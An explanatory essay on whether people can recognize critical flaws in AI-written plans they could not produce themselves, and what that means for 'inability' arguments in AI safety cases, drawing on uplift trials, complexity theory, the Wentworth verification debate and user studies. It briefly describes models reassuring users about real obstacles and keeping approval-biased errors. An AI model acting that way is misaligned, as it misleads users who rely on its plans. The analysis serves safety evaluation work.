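# Whether humans can recognize flawed AI plans they could not have produced themselves

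## What is the question, and why does it matter for claims that an AI is harmless?

An AI model can write a plan in almost any field within minutes, including laboratory protocols, routes for making chemicals, multi-step attacks on computer networks, and experimental designs. Some of these plans contain a critical flaw, which is an error or gap that makes the whole plan fail unless someone repairs it. People often ask for plans they could not have written themselves, and it is unclear whether they can tell a flawed plan from a sound one.

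A firm that acts on a bad plan loses money, so people who use AI at work need to be good at spotting its errors, but the same skill could make an attacker more dangerous. Developers test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical infrastructure, and they reassure the public partly by saying that the models still get important things wrong. Those errors protect people only if the would-be attacker misses them or cannot fix them.

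### How an inability argument works

The formal version of this reassurance is a safety case, an idea AI researchers borrowed from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could use into four families, and illustrates them with reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber may be in jail (control), the robber may be honest (trustworthiness), the head of the security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference), or the robber may be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability). An inability argument claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even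 with every restriction removed.

To argue that a model is too weak to cause harm, a developer first names a specific harm. A red team, people who play the attacker, then lists the ways users or the model itself could cause it. Testing those ways directly would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the real thing. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on worked examples of the task), because a model can have abilities that a plain request does not bring out. The developer must also argue that the model will stay this weak for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers. Since no red team thinks of everything, Clymer and colleagues advise a margin of safety, meaning that the model should fail easier versions of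 the task as well.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to cyberattacks. It breaks the claim "no unacceptable cyber risk" into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The paper's example is a technically minded non-expert who looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the contestant has to extract a hidden string from a target system. Developers evaluate the easiest attacks first, reasoning that a model too weak to enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

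*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on models' inability to cause serious harm, and that later ones could not, because models would eventually cross dangerous capability thresholds. This has more or less happened for known biological and chemical weapons. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, so it added protections as a precaution.

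The inability argument is still in use for new kinds of weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February called the risk low because Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model at the time, was not capable enough to add much to it. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion, on the grounds that the model has few original ideas, judges strategy poorly, is badly calibrated (its confidence does not match its accuracy), and has "a tendency to make mistakes that require significant expertise to catch". The last reason is partly a claim about the people using the model, since it holds only if they lack that expertise.

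By November the company had a stronger model, Mythos 5.2, and placed it below the threshold too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision. He also expects someone to eventually work around the ways these models fail, and he is not convinced that the company's testing would detect this in advance.

### A model with a partner

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of the inability claim in its broadest form: the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Read literally, that includes use by someone who checks the model's output and corrects it, which many tests don't cover. In an illustrative table, Clymer and colleagues pair the threat of a terrorist asking chatbots for detailed instructions with the proxy task of answering more than half of a set of related questions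 correctly. This test doesn't involve a user. A model that gets 45% right would fail it and so count as safe, but whether the model is safe depends on whether its user can tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step plan right 80% of the time, independently of the other steps. The whole plan is then right in about 11% of cases (0.8^10). If a partner finds and repairs half of the wrong steps and never spoils a right one, each step is right 90% of the time, and the whole plan is right in about 35% of cases (0.9^10). If the partner repairs 90% of the wrong steps, the figure rises to about 82% (0.98^10). An evaluator who tested the model alone would record 11% in all three cases. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because real errors are not independent and some are much harder to find than others.

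A person and a model working on one task form a human-AI team, and the relevant measure is their joint result. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet. (In its reports on actual misuse, Anthropic (2026) uses the word for how much more harm people caused with AI than without it.) Goemans and colleagues' central claim is that a model "cannot uplift" a technical non-expert, meaning that it cannot raise that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. They describe three ways to test this: let the model work alone, let it work with some human oversight, or run an experiment in which people use it in conversation. Only the experiment observes the team directly, but it is expensive and hard to do well, partly because volunteers may not be as determined as real attackers. Goemans and colleagues concede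 that an inability case is less credible without reliable data of this kind.

A model judged incapable of a dangerous task can still provide substantial uplift to people attempting it. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models and added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true because Anthropic now defines the threshold by whether a model can stand in for scarce world-class specialists, and a model that can't do so can still greatly help people who supply part of the expertise themselves. Anthropic was confident that a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability, but was unsure how much it might speed up those who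 already have expertise.

It also matters when the flaws are counted. Anthropic's February report drew on an uplift trial in which experts with PhD-level training had to work out a demanding virology protocol. The company had decided in advance that an average of 1.8 or more critical failures per plan would rule out the capability it was worried about, and the average was 5.6. Those failures remained in the finished plans after participants had corrected the ones they noticed, so the count is much better evidence about a person and a model working together than the same number of errors in a model's unedited output would be. It is evidence about those participants in the time they had, and different people might have left fewer failures.

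### Four things a partner can do

Suppose a gardener asks an AI model to design a trial to test whether a new fertilizer increases tomato yields. The model proposes growing forty pots of tomatoes in a greenhouse. Twenty get the fertilizer and stand along the sunny side, and the other twenty get none and stand against the shaded wall. Under the plan, the gardener waters all the pots equally, weighs the ripe fruit over the summer, and concludes that the fertilizer works if the treated pots have a higher average yield.

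The gardener could follow this tidy plan perfectly and still learn nothing about the fertilizer. Tomatoes produce more fruit in the sun, so a heavier harvest on the sunny side could come from the light, the fertilizer or both, and the gardener couldn't tell which.

A ten-year-old could notice that one row of pots gets all the sun and object that this is unfair, without knowing how it affects the result. A gardener would expect the sunny row to grow better even without fertilizer, and might add that pots in the sun dry out faster, so the same watering leaves them drier. His natural remedy is to move every pot into the sun. That helps, but it leaves other differences, such as a draught from the door or his own habit of giving the sturdier seedlings to the row he hopes will do well. A statistician who has never grown anything can reject the design without knowing about the sun, because it has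 no step that decides by chance which pots get the fertilizer and where they stand. Drawing lots guards against differences in light and draught, and against causes nobody has thought of, because neither group is then favoured in advance. But she would probably miss a badly chosen dose of fertilizer that the gardener would spot.

So "seeing the flaw" covers several different acts. A partner can *sense* that something is wrong, as a neighbour might if he heard that the trial will prove a doubled harvest and thought this too good to be true. He can *locate* the flaw, which the child does and the neighbour does not. He can *repair* it, either partly, as the gardener does, or fully, as the statistician does. Or he can *abandon* the plan, which anyone with enough doubt can do without understanding the flaw.

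These differences matter a great deal for an inability argument, because a flawed plan succeeds only if it is repaired. It fails if the attacker abandons it, or senses trouble and presses on regardless. But an attacker who senses a problem does not have to make the repair himself, because the model may do it for him. The red teamers who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it, and then revised its plans readily. If the neighbour asks the model "are you sure this is a fair test?", it may well suggest drawing lots. The model may also give way to a mistaken objection and drop a sound step, so a suspicious user can make a plan worse.

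Anthropic's most direct statement on the subject, in the same feedback, is that users who know how to challenge the model catch its errors more often, and other users carry them forward. This is an impression from test sessions, with no detection rate, and it does not separate noticing an error from fixing it. The company's scale for rating plans comes closer to measuring how much repair a plan still needs. The lowest grade means fundamental errors or critical gaps across several steps. The next is for plans with a plausible structure that still need substantial outside expertise, and the top grade is for plans that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes.

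### What a flaw leaves on the page

How hard a flaw is to notice depends on the partner and on what there is to see. The tomato trial could have gone wrong in other ways.

| Class of flaw | In the tomato plan | What would give it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | One step sets up twenty pots per group, a later one compares thirty with thirty | Careful reading |
| Fabricated fact | The plan cites a successful earlier trial that never took place | Looking up the source |
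| Wrong quantity | The dose is ten times too high | The label, or a feel for normal doses |
| Omission | No step assigns the pots by chance | Knowing what a complete plan contains |
| Poor overall approach | The gardener grows tomatoes in an open field, and the trial uses pots under glass | Knowing the aim and the alternatives |

The original flaw does not fit neatly in one row. Anyone can read which place is sunny and which is shaded, and this gives the child something to notice, but the cause of the trouble is a missing step. If the model had written "bench A" and "bench B" instead, the child would have had nothing to object to. The gardener would have needed to remember which bench gets the sun, and only the statistician would have been no worse off.

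Most of these classes appear in the developers' own accounts of their models. The red teamers working with Mythos 5.1 recorded scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses, so they saw both wrong quantities and fabricated facts. Scientifically trained Anthropic staff produced plans with significant gaps, despite their own subject knowledge. Expert and generalist participants alike found that the model kept returning to the same design however they phrased the request. In the February report, experts complained of invented citations and of a model that could not tell its valuable ideas from its implausible ones. A reader can catch an invented citation with a few minutes on a search engine, but a poor choice of approach is harder to catch because there is nothing to look up and each step may be correct.

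People tend to approach this subject with one of two intuitions. The first is that checking is easier than making. Someone who could not solve a crossword clue often sees at once that the answer fits, and complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are, makes this idea precise for certain problems. The second is that people who need help cannot tell when it is bad, because spotting the error takes the same knowledge they needed help with. Both apply in the greenhouse example. The child notices the sunny row despite being unable to design the trial, but a gardener who has not heard of random assignment will not notice that it is missing. Anthropic relies on the second intuition when it counts it against Mythos 5.1 that its mistakes take significant expertise to catch.

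## Is checking a plan easier than making one?

Most people who believe that checking is easier than making have something like a Sudoku in mind. A hard grid can take an hour to fill in, but checking a finished one for repeated digits takes a minute or two and requires only knowing the rules. If plans were like this, a model's mistakes would offer very little protection, because someone who couldn't write the plan could reject the bad ones and keep asking until they got a good one.

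### What complexity theory says about checking

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps a computer needs grows with the size of the problem. They call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve this fast. NP is the class of problems whose answers it can verify this fast, which is the definition most people outside computer science learn, according to Wayne in *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard*. More exactly, whenever the answer to a problem in NP is yes, there is short evidence for it, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly.

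The number 89 is a certificate that 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 100, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. Checking this takes one multiplication. Someone without the certificate could try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 24th attempt. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this.

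Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. It was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (December 2026). Most researchers expect the answer to be no, which would mean that some problems have solutions that anyone can check quickly but that no fast method can find.

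Problems in NP are guaranteed to have short proofs only for yes answers. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a Sudoku has none. Similarly, a single example is enough to show that a plan has a flaw, but showing that it has none requires ruling out everything that could go wrong.

### Tasks that are cheap to verify

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sorts everyday tasks by how hard they are to check compared with doing them. Sudokus and crosswords are easier to check than to solve. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program takes about as much work as writing one. Other tasks are harder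 to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in five seconds, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

Wei is mainly interested in training AI. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. He lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. A person deciding whether to trust a single plan has little use for bulk checking or fine ranking, but the other three properties matter as much to that person as they do in training.

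If Wei's law is right, training removes mistakes most effectively where checking is easy, so the mistakes that remain in a model's plans will tend to be where checking is hard. The Sudoku intuition would then become a worse guide for people reading those plans as models improve. This is an inference from the law, and nobody has measured it for plans.

Wei also points out that preparation makes checking easier. Marking a competition math problem is trivial with the answer key, and so is checking a coding exercise with a good set of test cases. How hard a plan is to check therefore depends partly on what the checker did beforehand.

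### Wentworth's case for no

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks the appeal to NP is close to circular. NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. He writes in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that P ≠ NP would therefore only show that checking is easier than making for problems in that class.

His counterexample is the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program eventually stops or runs forever. Writing a program that stops is trivial, since one line that prints "hello" will do, but no method can correctly determine whether every possible program stops. If such a checker existed, someone could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. If the prediction is "stops", the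 contrary program runs forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the reverse of what the checker predicts about it, so the checker is wrong in at least this case.

Wentworth also draws evidence from objects in his house. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicts that if he researched his keyboard, chair, refrigerator or carpet in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. In the comments, he gives the example of a desk and screen that hold his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, his neck hurts later, and it takes some examination to work out why. He attributes the general difficulty to not knowing "what to pay attention to".

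He was arguing about whether people could safely hand AI safety research over to AI systems and check the results. He takes Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, to believe that they could because checking is generally easy, though several commenters who know that debate thought this a poor account of Christiano's view. Easy checking would help people delegate research safely, but it would weaken an inability argument, because the person checking may be an attacker.

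A long comment under the same post supports Wentworth with harder cases. In one, someone outsources part of an app, gets back a lot of C code, and needs to know whether it does what they want and is free of security holes. Software exists that can prove such things, but the buyer first has to specify what they want in a formal language, which can be as much work as writing the code. In another, someone reads a medical paper claiming that a certain protein affects inflammation during surgery. A few quick checks might expose incompetently faked data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the result is right.

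Wei's website and the contracted code seem to support opposite answers because the two buyers are checking different things. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, describes it as easy to verify that code passes a specific test and hard to verify that it fulfills a specification. A layperson can run a specific test, such as uploading a photo and seeing it appear, but would not know that a stranger can read everyone's private messages.

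### Ask again, or check only this one

A commenter under Wentworth's first post raised two objections that bear on flawed plans. The first was that the intuition that checking is easier than making comes from everyday experience and has little to do with NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit. The second objection compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but one can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, someone who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for a simpler one.

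This is a good reply, but it applies only when a simpler version exists and the checker notices the difficulty. A traveller can't ask for an obviously safe route across a desert that has none, and the gardener in the tomato trial, who has never heard of random assignment, would not think to send the plan back. A commenter on the later post argues that outputs a reviewer is unsure about aren't very risky, because the reviewer can ask for an explanation, unlike outputs the reviewer confidently misjudges.

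The other objection is that the halting theorem rules out a method for checking every possible program, while a person with a plan only has to check that plan. Anyone can see, for example, that a blank program stops. This objection is right, so we can learn almost nothing from the theorem alone about whether a user can check a given protocol. But some individual things are easier to make than to check. Another commenter's example, which is better than Wentworth's, is a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Making one only requires multiplying two primes. Checking whether a given number is one requires factoring it, as far as anyone knows, which is manageable for 8,633 and hopeless for Cook's number.

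Checking becomes easy if the maker also gives the checker the two primes, because the only difficulty was that the checker lacked information the maker had. One commenter raised the same objection to the halting example, which offers a program without a proof that it stops. A checker can insist on a proof and reject any that is too hard to follow. This largely answers Wentworth's argument where mathematics is concerned. A plan in the physical world is different because the model may also lack the missing information, and asking it for a justification may only produce more plausible text.

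A reply defending the post then turned to deliberate deception, arguing that the real trouble starts when somebody searches for cases that will fool the checker, since that person will avoid borderline ones. Most flaws that matter to an inability argument are ordinary errors that nobody planted to deceive, which makes the user's job easier, though perhaps less than it seems. If people rate a model's answers during training, training can remove only the errors they notice, and errors that look right to them survive.

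Whether checking a plan is easier than making one depends partly on how many of its flaws the checker has to catch. The defender of the post remarked that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't need to catch every problem. The other side answered that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to an AI. That may be true of fraud, where the risk of exposure deters people. But a user who wants a plan to succeed has to deal with every critical flaw, and the odds of catching them all fall quickly as their number grows.

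Flaws are much easier to recognize when someone else points them out. It is hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually much easier to confirm a correct report of one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI safety researcher Jan Leike says the same of ordinary bugs and would like to use AI models to point out flaws. But as another commenter noted, repeatedly fixing reported problems doesn't show that none remain.

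Wentworth is right that NP gives no reason to expect plans to be easy to check, and his critics are right that the halting problem gives no reason to expect them to be hard to check. The critics also pointed out that he conflated the claim that checking is easier than making with the claim that checking is easy. One of them, commenting on the later post, was not much concerned about hidden defects in a refrigerator unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Wentworth replied that he never claimed most properties were hard to verify. One property that is both essential and hard to verify is enough for his argument.

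Wentworth's standard is the better one for flawed plans, because a single critical flaw makes the whole plan fail. A user who misses the flaw isn't helped by the fact that finding it would have been easier than writing the plan. The household examples also favour the critics in a way that doesn't carry over to plans. People can tell that a chair holds their weight by sitting on it, but until someone carries out a plan, they can only judge it by reading it.

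### How mathematicians check what they could not have found

Mathematicians regularly accept results they could not have produced. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use for oranges. The proof, which Hales completed with Samuel Ferguson, took up hundreds of pages and relied on long computer calculations. A panel of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of the calculations.

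Hales then started Flyspeck, a project to have a computer check the entire argument. The team finished in August 2014, and Hales, Adams, Bauer and colleagues (2017) described the result in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. They used the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Lean is a more recent one. In a proof assistant, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check doesn't depend on what the proof is about or why anyone would attempt it that way.

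The proof assistant's kernel can't check whether the formal statement of the Kepler conjecture matches what mathematicians mean by it. A person has to confirm that, and also that the proof uses no extra assumptions. This takes some expertise, though far less than finding or following the proof.

Refuting a conjecture can be much simpler. In 1769 Leonhard Euler proposed, as part of a more general conjecture, that adding two, three or four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never gives another fifth power. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's conjecture on sums of like powers*, published an exception found by computer search: 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224 without knowing how the numbers were found.

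The counterexample was a certificate, like the number 89 in the factoring problem, and routine calculation was enough to check it. The Kepler conjecture had no certificate that short, so a machine went through the argument instead. Neither case was settled by experts reading a proof, a method with a more mixed record. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap. Cunningham lists the soundness of a human-written proof among the things that take a lot of work to check, and recommends having a model write its proof in Lean so that a computer can validate it.

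Lean also catches omissions, which are the hardest flaws for a reader to see in ordinary prose because every remaining sentence still looks fine. If a Lean proof leaves out a premise, the next step no longer follows and the kernel rejects it.

### Four kinds of plan against the same conditions

The easy cases share three features. They have a *stated success test*, meaning that everyone agrees beforehand on what would count as a correct answer. Choosing the best refrigerator has no such test, and one commenter under Wentworth's later post observed that more computing power wouldn't help, because nobody can write down what the computer should compute. The work also breaks into *local steps*, each of which the checker can judge from what came before without understanding the whole. Finally, the page contains *complete information*. A formal proof includes everything the kernel needs, while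 the truth of the medical paper depends on what happened in a laboratory.

The plans that developers worry about only partly meet these conditions. The ratings below are judgments about such plans in general, and individual plans will differ.

| Kind of plan | Stated success test | Local steps | Complete information on the page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory protocol | Usually, but it applies only once the work is done | Partly | No |
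| Synthesis route | Yes, the intended product in a usable amount | More than most | Partly |
| Attack chain | Yes, and a sharp one | Partly, since each step relies on the one before | No, much depends on the target |
| Experimental design | Often vague | No, since validity depends on the whole | Much of it |

A laboratory protocol resembles a bread recipe. A reader can check that the quantities add up and that the oven is turned on before the loaf goes in. But a baker understands "knead until smooth" in a way the page doesn't explain, and a recipe can leave out a step that experienced bakers would supply without thinking. Because this tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put in writing, is missing from the page, a protocol is difficult to judge even when every written step is correct. Whether the loaf rises is a clear test of the recipe, but a reader can't apply it without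 baking.

Synthesis routes are closer to a proof, because a chemist can examine each conversion from one compound to the next separately. Some checks are simple, such as confirming that no atoms appear from nowhere. These checks can show that a step is impossible, but judging whether it will work well requires knowledge of the reaction conditions and experience with similar reactions. A chemist may find that experience in the published literature, so a route made of well-documented steps is easier to check than a new one. A route can also fail as a whole even if every step passes its own check, because the losses at each step multiply. Ten steps that each keep 70% of the material leave less than 3% at the end.

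An attack chain has the clearest success test of the four, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. In the capture-the-flag puzzles that developers use in cyber evaluations, success means finding a hidden string. But an attack chain is hard to verify on paper, because whether a step works depends on how the target's owner has set up the system. The plan may depend on an assumption about that setup, and someone who follows the reasoning perfectly may have no way of knowing that the assumption is false. Attackers can often find out by trying the plan, so checking it by reading matters less here than in biology or chemistry.

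Experimental designs are unusual because much of what a checker needs is on the page, which is how the statistician could fault the tomato trial. But a layperson wouldn't recognise the right test to apply to the design. The gardener may think the trial has succeeded if it produces a clear difference between the two groups, and a badly designed trial can do that just as well as a good one. Checking the steps one by one doesn't help either, since there is nothing wrong with watering the pots equally or weighing the fruit. The checker has to know to ask whether anything other than the fertilizer could explain the result.

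## Can a person judge work they lack the skill to do?

A statistician asks what else could explain a result because she has to ask that whenever she designs a trial. The best-known argument that people who need help can't judge the help they get comes from psychology, and its most famous evidence is weaker than most people think.

### The dual burden

Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that unskilled people make mistakes and that their lack of skill also keeps them from noticing. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and see nothing wrong when others do. In four studies, participants took tests of humor, grammar or logic and estimated how well they had done. On average, people in the bottom quarter did better than 12% of participants but thought they had done better than 62%.

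But the best participants gave almost the same answer. According to Scientific American, they thought they had beaten 68%. If everyone guesses in the sixties whatever their skill, the people at the bottom will be furthest off, even if nobody is blind to their own mistakes. Luck exaggerates the pattern, because some of the lowest scorers had a bad day and reasonably expected better. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) argue in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that the ends of the scale matter too, because a person who scores close to zero has almost no room to guess too low.

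*Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) tried to separate these explanations. It measured people's skill on one set of trials and their errors of self-assessment on another, to remove the effect of luck on a single test. The weaker performers still overestimated themselves more, but this pattern came overwhelmingly from their scores. Differences in how well people monitored their own performance contributed almost nothing. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) examined another kind of skill and reached the conclusion in its title.

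Kruger and Dunning also tested whether people can judge someone else's work, which matters more here than how they rate themselves. In a follow-up to their grammar test, they invited the top and bottom quarters back to grade other participants' answers, and the weaker group graded less accurately. Luck in the first test can't explain this, since it would make the two groups more alike the second time. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, a later study of self-assessment, also cites the grammar study as evidence against a purely statistical explanation. In the last of their four studies, Kruger and Dunning gave some participants a short lesson in logic, and the weaker ones became more realistic about their own results. A little training may therefore be enough to improve someone's judgment, which would weaken an inability argument that assumes users stay ignorant.

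Grammar is close to the ideal case for the theory that judging work takes the same skill as doing it, because a grader has to answer a grammar question to grade someone else's answer. Someone checking a completed Sudoku only needs to know the rules. Checking a plan involves both kinds of work, since any careful reader can find a contradiction in it, but finding a missing step takes much the same skill as writing the plan.

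### Judging the adviser

People who can't judge advice often judge the adviser instead. In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined how well this can work when a layperson has to choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts can tell whether it is true and *exoteric* if anyone can. A layperson can directly follow only the parts of an expert's argument that rest on exoteric premises.

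When the premises are esoteric, the layperson can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them, this is some evidence in favour of the first, though Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show that someone is a practised debater. He then discusses four kinds of evidence from outside the argument: whether other experts agree, whether qualified people vouch for the expert (for example, by awarding a degree), whether the expert has a bias or something to gain, and the expert's track record.

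Goldman had the most hope for track records, because claims that only experts can assess at first can become checkable by anyone later. Few people can check an astronomer's calculation of a future eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. A user of an AI model has a similar track record in the recipes that worked and the programs that ran. But that record comes from tasks whose results the user could see, and a model that is excellent at one kind of task can be poor at another. Someone planning a first attempt at something has no past results in the relevant field.

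Agreement is easy to get and hard to interpret. A user can ask the same model five times, or ask five models. Goldman pointed out that a second opinion adds nothing if the second person would have agreed with the first no matter what, as a guru's disciples would. Five answers from one model are a lot like five disciples, and different models may share mistakes because their developers trained them on much of the same text. (A model that looks specifically for faults is a different case.)

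AI models have plenty of credentials, since developers publish their scores on professional exams. As for interests, a chatbot earns no commission, but developers train models partly on what people approve of, which can bias answers towards what users want to hear. Users can also raise objections, but a model replies smoothly whether or not it is right, so a smooth reply is even weaker evidence of being right than it would be in a human debate.

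An AI plan comes with some version of every sign on Goldman's list, but most of these signs are about the model that wrote it. A good model's flawed plan comes with the same exam scores and track record as its sound plans. A user can judge from these signs how far to trust the model in general, but has to read the plans to find out which one will fail.

### What readers notice

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured which errors people notice when they read a model's reasoning. The researchers gave a model 400 moral scenarios, each consisting of a picture and a short text, and had it reason step by step about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They checked that the reasoning was sound, then left some of it unchanged and damaged the rest by removing a critical premise, introducing a contradiction, or adding a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the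 text (a hallucination).

Each of the 800 paid participants read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
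| Missing premise | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About one in six readers of sound reasoning reported an error, so some of the people who seemed to catch a planted error were probably just suspicious. An omission raised the share of readers who objected by 24 percentage points over this baseline, while the other two errors raised it by more than 50. Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as readers of sound reasoning did (3.12 against 3.23).

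Readers were worst at noticing omissions, which leave nothing on the page to point at. Park and colleagues suggest that readers also miss them because people often leave out obvious premises, so a reader who comes across a gap may fill it in without asking whether the missing premise is true. They also found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the unedited reasoning they examined from six models, making omissions the most common of the three types of error.

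The participants needed no special training to think about these scenarios, so their detection rates show what people miss even when they have the relevant knowledge. Someone reading a laboratory protocol without the relevant knowledge would probably miss more. But the participants had little at stake, and each read only one short text. Also, when a moral argument is missing a premise, its verdict may still be correct, whereas a missing step can ruin a plan.

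He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, came closer to the question by giving people plans to judge. An AI assistant built on GPT-3.5, already an old model, wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking flights, and then carried them out in a simulation. Three plans were flawed and three were sound. The 248 participants said whether they trusted each plan to give the correct outcome. About half could edit the plans first.

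Among those who couldn't edit, between 3% and 21% distrusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and the group, and between 3% and 19% distrusted the sound ones. Both sets of figures average about 13%, so these readers did not distinguish flawed plans from sound ones. People with more experience of language models trusted the assistant more but were no better at telling which plans were sound.

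This result slightly understates the participants' judgment, because two of the flawed plans often worked anyway. The plan for paying a credit card bill succeeded 78% of the time with no human involvement, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a better test because it always failed unless someone edited it. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both in a single step, and the software carried out only one action per step, so the second exchange never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, but only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted the plan.

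Being able to edit the plan helped very little. In the two groups that could edit it, 10% and 13% ended up with the correct result. One participant, who found the planning stage difficult, wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Editing also damaged plans that had been fine. The alarm task succeeded 89% to 95% of the time when nobody could change the plan, and 75% to 82% when people could. The ten-step calculation at the start assumed a partner who never spoils a correct step, but these partners sometimes did. A person who can't tell good steps from bad ones can make the human-AI team perform worse than the model alone.

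### When the public uses a model that knows the answer

The largest gap between a model and its users comes from a study of medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,298 UK participants read descriptions of medical situations they might face at home, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to name the possible causes and decide what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

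When given the full description directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group, who had no model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used one. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, largely because users left out necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. The user's first message was incomplete in 16 of them, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

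*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" between exam questions, which present a case already put into words, and real consultations, where patients must describe their own case without knowing which details matter. The paper also cites an evaluation of the medical chatbot ChatGPT Health, in which the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. A model can reason correctly from a misleading description and still give bad advice. If the patient left out a detail because they thought it didn't matter, they are badly placed to see that the omission caused the error.

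The rest of the loss came after the models had suggested conditions. They suggested an average of 2.21 per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the users' judgment added very little. However, some users steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and one seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later.

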